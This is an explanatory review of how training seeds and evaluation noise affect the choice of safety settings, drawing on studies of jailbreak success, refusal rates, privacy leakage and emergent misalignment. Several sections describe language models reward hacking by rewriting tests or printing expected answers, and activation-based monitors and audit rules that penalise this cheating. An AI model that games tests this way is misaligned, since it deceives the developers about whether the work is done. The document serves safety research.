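# Choosing training and safety settings when runs and safety scores vary

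## What is being tuned, and what changes when a run is repeated?

In hyperparameter tuning, developers choose the values that training does not learn. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, its weights, so that the model makes fewer errors or earns more reward. Before training starts, developers have to decide how large each adjustment should be (the learning rate), how many adjustments to make, and how to build the network. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) adds the regularisation coefficients, which set how strongly training favours simpler solutions. One complete choice of these values is a *setting*. *Safety settings* are the values that developers choose mainly for their effect on harmful behaviour, such as the weight of a penalty, the share of safety examples in the training data, or the step at which training stops.

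People usually choose a setting by running a *sweep*, in which they train a model under each of several settings, score the models and keep the setting with the best score. But training twice under the same setting produces two different models, and scoring the same model twice can produce two different scores, so a setting may score best by chance.

### A penalty for cheating

A language model that learns to program by reinforcement learning earns a reward when its code passes a set of tests. It can earn the same reward by rewriting the tests, or by printing the expected answers without computing them. Researchers call this reward hacking. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, trained Qwen3-8B, an openly released model with eight billion weights, in a coding environment designed to elicit such cheating, and subtracted a penalty from the reward:

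reward = pass − λ × monitor score

Here "pass" is 1 if the visible tests pass and 0 otherwise. The monitor is a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to score how much an attempt looks like cheating, from 0 to 1. The weight λ is the safety setting.

A low weight permits cheating because a successful cheat can earn more than an honest failure even when the monitor gives it the maximum score of 1. At λ = 0.5, such a cheat earns 0.5, while an honest failure earns about 0. The training algorithm compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces the better ones, so it reinforces the cheat. At λ = 1, a successful cheat still earns a small positive reward whenever its monitor score is below 1. Its reward turns negative once the score passes 0.5 at λ = 2, or 0.1 at λ = 10. The results followed this pattern. In one of the two training conditions, cheats made up 82%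 of passing solutions without a penalty, 81% at λ = 0.5, 30% at λ = 1 and 3% at λ = 10. Over the same range, honest passes rose from 8% to 27% of all attempts.

A high weight may make the model less useful, because it also multiplies mistaken scores. An honest, passing solution with a mistaken score of 0.2 gets a reward of 0.8 at λ = 1 but −1 at λ = 10, which is worse than failing honestly. Training could then steer the model away from correct solutions that look suspicious. Jiang and colleagues did not observe this effect. In their other training condition, honest passes made up 28.7% of attempts at both λ = 2 and λ = 10. But given a cheating and an honest attempt at the same problem, their monitor scored the cheating one higher about 98% of the time. A less accurate monitor could give a different result.

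With one version of the monitor, cheating made up 2.4% of passes at a weight of λ = 2 and 4.7% at λ = 10. With a second version, λ = 10 had the lower rate, 1.5% against 3.0% at λ = 2. Each figure is an average over 8 to 16 separately trained models. The averages alone can't show whether the two monitors need different weights or whether chance produces differences of this size.

The best value also depends on the other values in the setting. At λ = 1, the model still cheated in 30% of its passes over the first 120 training steps, but six models that continued training reached 0% between steps 260 and 360. The best value depends on the task as well. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used arithmetic puzzles and deducted a flat 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward of a detected cheat. Even after the largest deduction, a cheat earned more than an honest failure. All three deductions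 nevertheless brought cheating below 20%, with larger deductions reducing it further, while honest performance kept improving. This is probably because the model could more often find honest solutions, which earned the full reward. Whatever the reason, a penalty weight is hard to interpret without knowing the data and code used with it. The setting, data and code together are called the *recipe*, which covers everything except what chance decides.

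### What chance decides during training

A *run* is one execution of training under a recipe, and a *checkpoint* is the trained model saved from it. Most of the controlled randomness in a run comes from a random-number generator, which starts from a single number, the *seed*. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (Raste, Singh and colleagues, 2022) lists what the seed controls in an ordinary neural network: the initial weights, the order of the training examples, the units that training switches off at random to prevent overfitting (dropout), and the examples held back to decide when to stop. A different seed changes all of these without changing the recipe.

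Fine-tuning starts from an existing model, so most of its initial weights are not random. Repeated runs can still differ in the order of the data and in the starting values of any small matrices that the developers add and train in place of the full model. Reinforcement learning adds another source of variation, the *rollouts*, which are attempts that the model samples and then learns from. The penalty experiment used eight rollouts in each training step. If one run happens to sample a cheat early, that changes the update, and the updated model produces different attempts at the next step, so two runs that began alike can diverge.

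Hardware can also make repeated runs differ. Computers round when they add, so the sum of many numbers depends slightly on their order, and the parallel processors of a graphics card (GPU) do not always add in the same order. Raste and colleagues avoided this by training on ordinary processors, where 50 repetitions on one dataset with every seed fixed gave identical results. A fixed seed guarantees much less on GPUs. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) twice repeated the whole pretraining of a published language model with one billion weights, using the original seed and bit-identical initial weights. They then gave each model the same safety training and measured how often each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which wrap a harmful request to get around a refusal, succeeded against it. Repeating pretraining with the same seed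 changed the prompts' success rates almost as much as using a different seed. After correction for sampling noise, these rates correlated at 0.985 between two models that shared a pretraining run, 0.844 between models from separate runs with the same seed, and 0.814 between models from runs with different seeds.

A seed is therefore best understood as a way to get another draw. A *replication* is another run of the same setting with a new seed.

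### What chance decides during evaluation

To compute a safety score, researchers usually give a checkpoint some prompts, collect its answers and have a judge, often another language model, decide which are harmful. Each step can add random variation to the score.

Safety scores vary partly because the prompts are a sample of all those the evaluator might have used. If a checkpoint answers a proportion *p* of all such prompts safely, its score on *n* independently drawn prompts has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). When *p* = 50%, the standard deviation is 5 percentage points with 100 prompts and 1.6 with 1,000.

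The answers vary as well, because language models normally pick each word at random from a probability distribution. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) reports safety rates for fixed models under five random seeds, with 100 attack prompts per model, and the standard deviation reached 4.8 points. Some of that variation came from the attack, an automated search for text that defeats refusals, which also relies on chance. Evaluators can remove the randomness in the answers by always taking the most probable word (greedy decoding). *WinDOM* (2026), a paper on small models that locate elements on a computer screen, reports that one checkpoint scored this way on different GPUs got 278 of 510 items right in all three runs. However, greedy answers may differ from those that users will see.

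The judge's verdicts can change from one reading to the next, and how much they change depends on the judge. *LPG* (2026) studies models that check text against a safety policy. In its tests, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, which answers with a short verdict, hardly changed across 15 repetitions at various levels of sampling randomness. Two judges can also disagree. When Jiang and colleagues had a second language model relabel about 107,000 coding attempts, it agreed with the original labels on 95.9% of them. That agreement is good, but the remaining 4% is large relative to cheating shares of 1 to 5%.

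If a judge errs in the same direction every time, repeating the evaluation won't reveal the error, because the error shifts every score without adding scatter. The judge in the jailbreak experiment missed many refusals. Its labels gave an average jailbreak success rate of 52.8%, and a human audit of those labels lowered the estimate to 27.8%.

### A model with two levels of chance

All of this fits into one line:

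measured score = mean of the setting + deviation of this run + deviation of this measurement

or, in symbols, *y* = *μ* + *u* + *e*. The data and code stay constant here, so that the setting stands for the whole recipe.

The mean *μ* is the average score over all the runs that the setting could produce, each measured without error, so it can't be observed directly. The deviation *u* is the difference between one checkpoint's true score and that average. It is fixed for a given checkpoint because it comes from the weights, and its variance between runs is the *training variance*. The deviation *e*, or *evaluation noise*, is the error in a single scoring of the checkpoint, and it changes when somebody scores the checkpoint again with new prompts, answers and verdicts. Suppose that a penalty weight leads to 10% cheating on average, but one run produces a checkpoint that cheats in 14% of cases,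 and a test of that checkpoint finds 12%. Then *μ* is 10, *u* is +4 and *e* is −2.

Using more prompts reduces *e* but not *u*, which only more runs can average out. A constant error in the judge's scores becomes part of *μ* and doesn't affect a comparison of settings as long as it is the same for all of them.

In image classifiers, the spread of *u* appears to change with the setting, though many calculations assume it is the same under every setting. Jordan (2024), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained networks 60,000 times for each of four training lengths, changing only the seed within each length. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy between runs was 0.52 percentage points after 4 passes through the data and 0.033 after 64. Raising the learning rate produced substantial variation between runs at about the point where average accuracy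 began to fall. Something similar seems likely for a penalty weight that only just deters cheating, since some runs may find a cheat that raises reward despite the penalty and others may not. Two settings with the same mean can therefore carry quite different risks.

### Approving a checkpoint and choosing a recipe

Which of these deviations matters depends on the decision at hand.

When a developer decides whether a finished checkpoint is safe enough to release, they need to know *μ* + *u*, the true score of that particular model. If the training run was lucky, the released model keeps the benefit, so it doesn't matter how other runs of the recipe would have turned out. Evaluation noise is the only source of uncertainty about this score, and the developer can reduce it with more prompts, more answers per prompt and a better judge.

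However, the prompts should be new. When Jordan split a set of test images in half, the quarter of fully trained networks that did best on the first half were on average only 0.02 points better than the rest on the second. Their apparent advantage came from the particular images in the first half. So even a score that repeats exactly on a fixed test set can partly reflect luck in which examples the set contains.

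A developer choosing a recipe will run it again, on updated data or for a larger model, and the next run will bring a new *u*. The choice therefore depends on the distribution of results across runs, including the mean, the spread and perhaps the worst cases. One checkpoint is a single draw from that distribution. Testing it on ten thousand more prompts would measure the sum *μ* + *u* more precisely but would not separate *μ* from *u*. The most effective attack can also change between runs. Chang and colleagues looked for the attack template that worked best against each of their models. With the same data throughout, the best template stayed the same in 67% of cases when only the seed of the later safety training changed, but in 27% when the pretraining run changed. If a developer hardened a recipe against the strongest attack on one checkpoint, a different attack would often be the strongest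 against the next.

Using a setting chosen on small runs for a larger run also assumes that the settings' ranking stays the same as the model grows. Repeating the small runs cannot test this assumption.

### A standing example

The example calculations use a safety score from 0 to 100. The candidate settings' true mean scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, and scores from repeated runs of any one setting have a standard deviation of 4.4 points.

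Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) measured the second figure in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*. It is rough because it comes from only three fine-tuning runs, and those runs were scored on accuracy, not safety. Other recipes vary much less. In *WinDOM*, for example, the three runs were within 0.9 points of one another on every benchmark. The 3 points are an assumption, but their size is plausible. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, the average success of jailbreaks had a standard deviation of 3.5 points across 25 pretraining datasets, although changing the dataset is not the same as changing the penalty weight.

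With these numbers, chance differences between runs affect scores more than the choice of setting does. Even if evaluation were perfect, scores from one run of each setting would have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4.4²), or about 5.3 points. If the run-to-run deviations are normally distributed, a setting that is truly 3 points better than another will score lower in nearly a third of comparisons that use one run of each.

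## How much do safety results differ between runs of one recipe?

The 4.4-point run-to-run figure in the standing example comes from accuracy scores. Researchers have also measured safety scores over repeated runs, but the evidence dates from 2025 and 2026 and comes almost entirely from models with at most 12 billion weights. Most studies relied on automatic judges, and few repeated a recipe more than five times.

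### Fine-tuning with five seeds

Fine-tuning a model on harmless examples often makes it more likely to answer harmful requests. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) studied this known side effect in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, separately on two public collections of ordinary questions and answers, Dolly and Alpaca, with 14,624 pairs in each. They trained each combination of model and dataset with five seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data (epochs). They then tested each checkpoint on 440 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark on which the safe response is to refuse. The harmfulness score is the share of requests that the model fulfilled, according to an automatic judge.

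The spread was widest after four epochs of training the Llama model on Dolly. The harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across five seeds, so the model fulfilled between about 321 and 361 of the 440 requests. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a range of 9 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4, close to the figure in the standing example. The usual spread in the experiment was smaller. The standard deviation is also very uncertain with only five runs, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate.

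A spread of this size matters more when the effect being measured is small. Fine-tuning on either collection made both models substantially more harmful, so one run per combination would have been enough to see the effect. Fraser and colleagues also varied the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks its words (temperature 0 is greedy decoding), and this had a smaller effect. The fine-tuned Llama models were more harmful on average at 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges over the five seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with a single run could have concluded otherwise. The difference between two similar penalty weights is probably closer in size to the temperature effect than to the fine-tuning effect.

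The spread also depends on what the score measures. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for each of three recipes that train Qwen3-8B to refuse more selectively. Over 12 epochs, the share of unsafe answers to harmful prompts never differed by more than 2.3 points between seeds, while the share of refusals on harmless prompts (over-refusal) differed by up to 8 points. Chang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated the last stage of fine-tuning on a model with one billion weights, changing only that stage's seed. The three resulting models refused 37.3%, 29.7% and 30.9% of harmless requests that sound suspicious, but all three refused between 88% and 92% of one set of harmful requests. This may be because rates near 0% or 100% have less room to vary, and because a model's response to a borderline request changes more easily. Since a safety setting can also make a model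 refuse too much, a developer who repeats runs only to check responses to harmful prompts could miss the larger variation in over-refusal.

### How much of the spread comes from scoring

At temperature 0, Fraser and colleagues attribute differences in safety scores between their checkpoints to the training seed alone. At 0.7, randomness in the answers adds to these differences. To measure that randomness separately, they scored the same checkpoint five times at 0.7. The scores varied, more for fine-tuned models than for the original ones. The researchers judged this variation large enough to affect how someone would interpret the result.

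With 440 fixed requests and a score near 0.78, randomness in the answers can give the score a standard deviation of at most √(0.78 × 0.22/440), or about 2 points. Five scores of the same checkpoint would then typically lie within 5 points of one another, so this randomness probably explains only part of the 9-point range.

With very few prompts, readers cannot distinguish variation between runs from sampling error by eye. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), a paper on protecting models against harmful fine-tuning, reports two independent runs of the same configuration. After the fine-tuning attack, their refusal rates differed by 20 percentage points, but the test had ten prompts, so the difference came from two answers. At a refusal rate of 50%, ten prompts give a 95% interval from 24% to 76%. The difference between the runs was about as large as several of the differences between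 methods in the same paper.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured evaluation noise by giving 876 harmful prompts to four fixed models with 7 to 12 billion weights. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, using five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures. A language model then labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. On average, 24.9% of prompts received more than one label across a model's 20 answers, and the figure ranged from 18% to 28% across the four models.

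Part of this variation comes from the boundary between refusing and partly answering. With only two labels, 17.8% of prompts changed label when partial answers counted as unsafe, and 11.4% when they counted as safe. Temperature also has an effect. Over five answers at the same temperature, 7.8% of prompts changed label at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. These percentages depend on the number of answers per prompt, because a single differing label counts as a change.

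Labels changed between seeds even at temperature 0, partly because the answers themselves changed. Llama 3.1 8B gave identical text under all five seeds for 73.4% of prompts, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%, probably because of rounding differences on graphics cards. The judge was also inconsistent. Among prompts with five identical answers, it gave mixed labels to 1 of 643 for Llama and 9 of 154 for Qwen. A second judge, which Larsen used on two of the models, agreed with the first on 89.1% of answers.

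Flips of this kind affect an average score less than one might expect from the 24.9%, because most of them cancel out. If a quarter of the 876 prompts were coin tosses between safe and unsafe and the rest never changed, the standard deviation of the overall score would be only about 0.8 points. This averaging doesn't help with individual prompts. With Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer had the same label as the majority of the 20 answers in 92.5% of cases. A developer who runs such a benchmark once and reads through the failures will see some requests that the model usually refuses and miss others that it usually answers.

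### The average failure rate in 150 models

Sampling more answers per prompt removes most of this noise, so the differences between the models themselves can be measured. Chang and colleagues did this on a larger scale than anyone else. They started from 25 public pretraining datasets, each with three pretraining runs under different seeds. They then gave every base model the same later training (*post-training*), including safety examples, under two seeds that changed only the order of the examples. This produced 25 × 3 × 2 = 150 models. Since the rest of the procedure stayed the same, each dataset defines one recipe with six trained models. Every model answered each jailbreak prompt 20 times at temperature 1, and its non-refusal rate on a prompt is the share of those answers that were not refusals.

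When this rate is averaged over all prompts, the dataset accounts for an estimated 49% of the variance between models (95% interval 12 to 70%), the pretraining run for 32% (16 to 59%) and the post-training seed for 19% (11 to 37%). About half of the estimated variance therefore comes from differences between runs of the same recipe, though the intervals are so wide that the true share could be considerably higher or lower. These estimates don't show that data matter more than chance.

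A single model's result estimated its dataset's average with a standard error of 3.44 points, about as large as the 3.5-point spread between datasets. When Chang and colleagues compared two datasets using one model from each, the order was the opposite of that given by the six-model averages in 23.4% of comparisons. Using three pretraining runs per dataset reduced the standard error to 1.99 points. These figures use the judge's uncorrected labels, which overstate failures. Correcting the labels would shrink both the standard errors and the differences between datasets by roughly half.

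A developer who tunes safety training usually starts from one fixed base model, so the pretraining run doesn't vary. The shares above then imply a standard deviation of about 2 points from the post-training seed alone, so the 4.4 points in the standing example look high for supervised safety training, though not for a less stable recipe.

### Which prompts fail

Two models can fail equally often but on different prompts. To compare the pattern of failures, Chang and colleagues listed each model's non-refusal rates on all the prompts and computed the correlation *r* between the lists of two models. It equals 1 when the rates of one model rise and fall exactly in line with the rates of the other. But each rate comes from only 20 answers, so noise would keep even two identical models below 1. They therefore used a correction that Spearman introduced in 1904:

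corrected correlation = *r* / √(*ρ*ₐ × *ρ*ᵦ)

Here *ρ* is a model's *reliability*, the expected correlation between its list and a second list from 20 new answers per prompt. It was estimated by splitting each prompt's 20 answers into two sets of ten and correlating the rates from the two sets. If that correlation is *h*, the reliability of the full 20 is 2*h*/(1 + *h*), so halves that correlate at 0.90 give a reliability of about 0.95. For one of the datasets, models from the same pretraining run had an uncorrected correlation of 0.930 and reliabilities of about 0.945, so the corrected correlation is 0.930/0.945 = 0.984.

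The table shows the correlations next to the variance shares for the average rate. Each row changes one more thing than the row above it, and the last column gives the share of variance attributed to that added change.

| What differs between two models | Corrected correlation of non-refusal rates | Share of variance in the average rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training seed | 0.984 | 19% (11–37%) |
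| Pretraining run as well | 0.811 | 32% (16–59%) |
| Dataset as well | 0.779 | 49% (12–70%) |

A new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and new data lowered it by only another 0.032. The order of the three correlations was the same for all 25 datasets. Two runs with a correlation of 0.811 share much of their pattern, but the most severe failures often did not carry over. Of the prompts that one model failed to refuse at least 90% of the time, 75.0% reached that level in a model from the same pretraining run, 60.9% in a model from another run on the same data, and 58.7% in a model trained on different data.

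The dataset accounts for the largest estimated share of the variation in how often a model fails, while the pretraining run matters most for which prompts it fails on. These results can differ because the average failure rate and the correlation between models across prompts respond to different changes. For example, a model with non-refusal rates of 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% on four prompts has an average of 50%. If new data raise every rate by 10 points, the average rises to 60% but the correlation with the first model stays at 1, because a correlation ignores a shift that all prompts share. If a new run instead produces rates of 60%, 80%, 20% and 40%, the average stays at 50% and the correlation falls to 0.6. The results fit a mixture of these two cases. Changing the data seems to move many prompts in the same direction, whereas a new pretraining run seems to raise some rates and lower others,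 and most of these changes cancel out in the average over 3,212 prompts.

Errors by the judge could exaggerate the contrast. Models from the same pretraining run tend to write nearly the same answers, so a judge that mislabels one answer will probably mislabel the other too. Two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand, without seeing the judge's verdicts. On these labels, the uncorrected correlation was 0.635 for models that shared a pretraining run and 0.479 for models that shared only the data. The gap was 0.156 (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294), compared with 0.203 on the judge's labels for the same answers. The contrast is therefore probably real, though its size is uncertain.

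The gap also appeared in models with 150 and 300 million weights, and it remained when the researchers used different safety examples. Nobody knows whether it persists in much larger models. Repeating pretraining for one of the billion-weight models took about 745 hours on a modern graphics card, compared with about 30 hours for post-training, and computing time rises steeply with model size.

### Repeating a run with its own seed

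Chang and colleagues' same-seed pretraining runs diverged almost immediately. In a short test with identical starting weights, data order and code, 93 to 96 of the model's 99 blocks of weights differed after the first update. The difference was about 2.5 millionths of the overall size of the weights, but it grew to about 2% by step 100. After a full rerun of 69,369 steps, the final weights were 94% as far from the original run's weights as those of a run with a different seed were.

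Changing computers between the original run and the reruns does not seem to be the cause. Two reruns on the same type of hardware correlated at 0.851 with each other, and the first of them correlated at 0.839 with the original, a difference that could be chance. Chang and colleagues also tested separately the two things the pretraining seed controls, initial weights and data order. Models that shared only one of these correlated at 0.822, whichever one it was, and models that shared neither correlated at 0.823. These comparisons cover one dataset and a few pretraining runs, so they could miss a small effect.

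By contrast, when the researchers repeated post-training on the same base models with the same seeds, the corrected correlation was 0.9999, even though they split the work differently across the graphics cards. Refusal rates on the seven sources of prompts moved by at most 2.2 points. Post-training is much shorter and starts from weights that are already trained, so small rounding differences probably have less opportunity to grow. Repeating a seed in supervised safety training can therefore come close to reproducing a result, but it is little help in predicting the results other seeds would give.

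### An effect that changed sign

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B to follow a group conversation and decide, after writing out its reasoning, whether to speak or stay silent. They measured whether the decision depends on the content of the reasoning, which matters to anyone who supervises a model by reading its reasoning. They did not measure harmfulness.

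One version of the test cut the reasoning off halfway and let the model decide. Another replaced it with neutral text of matching length. Before reinforcement learning, the cut changed 27.7% of decisions and the neutral text changed 40.3%. The difference, 12.6 percentage points, is the effect of the content that remained after the cut. A positive value means this content pulls the model back towards its original decision.

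Mendi and Bent then compared two rewards, with three training runs for each. The first rewarded only correct decisions. The second added a bonus when cutting the reasoning short changed the decision, which was meant to make the model rely more on its reasoning. The effect was +4.6, −7.0 and +11.0 points in the three runs with the first reward, and +8.0, +11.0 and +6.3 points with the second.

Each of the six results was statistically significant on its own, including the negative one. These results are consistent because each test compared decisions made by a single checkpoint. It could show that the effect in that checkpoint, *μ* + *u*, was not zero, but it could not measure how *u* varies between runs. Mendi and Bent therefore treat the training run, rather than the test item, as the unit for comparing rewards.

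Compared that way, the rewards are hard to tell apart. The averages are 2.9 and 8.4 points, and with three runs each, the standard error of the difference is about 5.4 points, nearly as large as the difference. A researcher who trained only one model under each reward could have found the bonus anywhere from 18 points better to nearly 5 points worse.

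## What happens when a safety setting is tested over several seeds?

A setting with a larger effect than Mendi and Bent's bonus would have stood out even with three runs. Whether an effect stands out depends on how far the change of setting moves the average score, compared with how widely runs of the same setting scatter. Few experiments on language-model safety vary both the setting and the seed, and those discussed here date from 2025 and 2026. In these experiments, a strong penalty changes the results far more than a new seed does, but neighbouring values of a setting often can't be told apart. The amount of scatter also depends on the setting.

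### Penalty weights

Jiang and colleagues experimented with a penalty weight λ for suspected cheating by training Qwen3-8B on two sets of programming problems. In one set, all visible tests were correct. The other set also included versions of the same problems with a test whose expected answer is wrong, so no honest solution can pass it. Every 20 steps up to step 120, they tested each run on 60 new problems with correct tests. The table gives averages over those evaluations.

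| Tests in the training problems | λ | Runs | Cheating, share of passes | Honest passes, share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0 | 8 or 12 | 85.1% | 8.3% |
| All correct | 2 | 8 | 2.4% | 28.7% |
| All correct | 10 | 11 | 4.7% | 28.7% |
| Some wrong | 0 | 8 or 12 | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| Some wrong | 0.5 | 16 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| Some wrong | 1 | 16 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| Some wrong | 10 | 16 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

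Jiang and colleagues found that a penalty weight of 10 lowered cheating by about 80 percentage points on both sets of problems. They give the number of runs without a penalty as 8 in one place and 12 in another, and their appendix lists the cheating share in the top row as 93.4%, but neither discrepancy affects the main result.

At weights (λ) up to 1, a successful cheat can still earn more than an honest failure. In training with some wrong tests at λ = 0.5, the monitor gave successful cheats an average score of 0.88 and failed attempts 0.16, so a cheat received a reward of 0.56 and a failure −0.08. At λ = 1, the scores were 0.89 and 0.05, which left rewards of 0.11 and −0.05. The cheat's lead therefore shrank from 0.64 to 0.16. The training algorithm rescales rewards within each group of eight attempts, so even a small lead can produce a large update. With a lead this small, the direction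 of a run may depend on which attempts it samples early on.

The scatter between runs fits this explanation. Jiang and colleagues repeated the λ = 1 experiment with a different monitor, which adds a question about honesty and a fixed answer to the finished solution and reads the model's activations at that point (a *self-report monitor*). Over 16 seeds, the 95% interval for the difference in cheating between the two monitors ran from −36.3 to +17.6 points. The standard deviation between runs follows from the width of this interval:

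53.9 / 3.92 ≈ 13.7 (standard error of the average difference)

13.7 × √16 ≈ 55 (standard deviation of the difference between two runs)

55 / √2 ≈ 39 (standard deviation of a single run)

The last step assumes that runs scatter equally under both monitors and that runs sharing a seed are no more alike than other runs. The same calculation gives a standard deviation of about 30 points at λ = 0.5 and 6 points at λ = 10. When cheating averages 30%, the standard deviation can't exceed √(0.3 × 0.7), or 46 points, and it reaches that limit only if every run cheats in all of its passes or in none. The standard deviation of 39 points at λ = 1 therefore suggests that many of those runs were close to one of these extremes. Runs seem to be least predictable when the weight is only just large enough to deter cheating.

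The scatter also helps in choosing between λ = 2 and λ = 10. The runs at λ = 10 with correct tests have a calculated standard deviation of about 7 points, so their average has a standard error of about 2 points. Under this monitor, the averages for the two weights differ by 2.3 points, which could easily be chance.

A few runs can also miss an occasional bad result. For the self-report monitor at λ = 2, Jiang and colleagues report average cheating of 2.8% in a table based on four seeds and 15.5% in another based on eight. If the four runs are among the eight, the other four averaged about 28%. A developer who saw only the four-seed average would have had good reason to think the setting worked.

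### Audit rules and privacy settings

Three seeds can be enough when a setting has a very large effect. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied training in which one test decides the reward and a second, more reliable test takes too many resources to run on every solution. They could run the second test on about a third of the solutions that passed the first. Any cheat they caught earned −2.5, compared with 3.5 for a pass and 0.5 for an ordinary failure. They varied one safety setting, the rule for choosing which solutions to check.

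The researchers trained Qwen3-4B for 40 steps on programming problems, with 16 attempts at each problem, and measured cheating as a share of all attempts over the last ten steps. One rule started with the problems on which the fewest attempts had passed, and it brought cheating close to zero in all three runs. Cheating ended between 36.3% and 51.7% when the researchers took the problems in random order, and between 45.6% and 55.8% when they picked single solutions at random. Cheating was more than 30 percentage points lower under the first rule than under either random rule, while runs of the same rule differed by at most about 15 points. The ranges of the two random rules overlap, so three runs cannot show which is better.

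The result follows from how training compares attempts at the same problem. If *k* out of *K* attempts pass and the others all get the reward for failure, each pass counts in the update with a weight, called its advantage, of

√((*K* − 1)(*K* − *k*) / (*K* × *k*))

With 16 attempts at a problem, the advantage is 3.75 for a single pass but only 0.97 for each pass when eight attempts succeed. Training therefore reinforces an undetected cheat nearly four times as strongly when it is the only pass, so checking a problem with only one pass corrects the most. Li and colleagues used this idea to predict whether training would suppress cheating. From each run's starting state, they calculated whether a rule would on balance reinforce or discourage the cheats in a fixed set of attempts. The prediction was correct in 33 of 39 runs across their experiments.

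These three-run ranges probably understate the full training variance. All the runs started from the same checkpoint, which had already trained for 80 steps and cheated in about 24% of attempts, so the seeds changed only the last 40 steps. Repeating the whole recipe would also change the starting checkpoint.

Settings can also matter more than seeds when developers regard those settings as equivalent. In *differentially private* training, developers limit the influence of each training example on an update and add random noise, so that the finished model reveals little about any one example. The formal guarantee compares two datasets, *D* and *D*′, that differ by a single example. For every set *S* of possible trained models,

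P(model from *D* is in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(model from *D*′ is in *S*) + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Developers can reach the same ε with many combinations of batch size, number of steps and learning rate if they adjust the noise to match.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Privacy Variance*, tested whether such combinations protect private information equally well. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b on profiles of invented authors under 60 combinations, with several seeds for each, and kept only the models that were nearly as useful as the most useful one. They asked each model which genre each author writes in. Models trained with some combinations revealed more than 80% of the genres and others almost none, at ε = 8 and on a dataset enlarged fourfold by paraphrasing.

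These figures are averages over seeds, and Hu and colleagues describe the effect of the seed as much smaller than that of the hyperparameters, so the differences come mainly from the settings. The guarantee allows large differences, because at ε = 8 the factor e^ε is almost 3,000. A regulator who measures leakage under one combination of settings can't assume that other combinations with the same ε are equally safe. Repeating the chosen setting with more seeds would not reveal this problem, since all of its runs would leak to a similar degree. Hu and colleagues also found that changes which made a model more useful often made it memorise more, so tuning can make the problem worse.

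### When to stop training

The effect of stopping training at a particular step is harder to separate from the effect of the seed. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it deceptive or hostile on unrelated subjects, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) looked for this effect in 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion weights. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, each for about 40 steps. Each copy then completed 240 neutral sentences three times, and a language model scored the 720 answers from 0 to 10 (fully aligned). They measured the effect as the secure copy's average score minus the insecure copy's.

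The researchers repeated this with a second seed for all but one model. The table shows the six models with a statistically significant effect (*p* < 0.05, marked with an asterisk) on at least one seed.

| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +3.06* | +4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | +1.02* | +1.21* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | +1.34 | +2.29* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.99 | +2.06* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | +0.34 | +1.00* |
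| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | +0.33 | −0.37* |

Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that two of the 12 models become misaligned consistently and three inconsistently. The insecure copy of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored significantly better than the secure copy on the second seed, so they do not count that model.

However, a count of significant results is a poor measure of consistency. Llama-3.1-70B missed significance on the first seed with a *p*-value of 0.051. Over both seeds, its effect averages 1.5 points and that of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base averages 1.8, both larger than the 1.1 points for Qwen3-235B, which counts as consistent. Assuming the effect varies equally between seeds for all 11 models with two seeds, its standard deviation is about 0.5 points, so a two-seed average has a standard error of about 0.4. By this rough estimate, Llama-3.1-70B and DeepSeek-V3.1-Base are probably affected too,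 so more than two models are probably vulnerable. Qwen3-30B-Base, with an average of 0.7, remains uncertain.

Schreiber and Goldstein also saved checkpoints during training and looked for the last one at which the insecure copy did not score significantly worse than the secure copy. This last safe step was step 8 on both seeds for DeepSeek-V3.1, but for Qwen3-235B it was step 24 on one seed and step 12 on the other. A developer who had seen only the first of these Qwen runs, and always stopped at step 24, would have trained the second for twice as long as was safe. Always stopping at step 12 would have avoided this, but the second run had learned only 75% of the coding task by then, whereas the first had learned 97% by step 24.

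The contrast was even greater on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. With one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had learned the whole coding task by its last safe step, step 20. With the other, it had learned only 6% by its last safe step, step 3. Llama-3.1-70B had learned 93% of the task by its last safe step with one seed, step 32, but none of it by its last safe step with the other, step 12. Early stopping therefore worked in only one of each model's two runs.

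Two seeds are too few to find a stopping step that is safe for future runs. A third run, trained the same way with a new seed, has a one-in-three chance of becoming unsafe before both of the others, because each of the three is equally likely to be first. After *n* runs, the chance that the next one becomes unsafe earlier than all of them is 1/(*n* + 1), ignoring ties, so it takes 19 runs to bring it down to 5%. It is safer to test the checkpoints of every run and let the stopping step vary.

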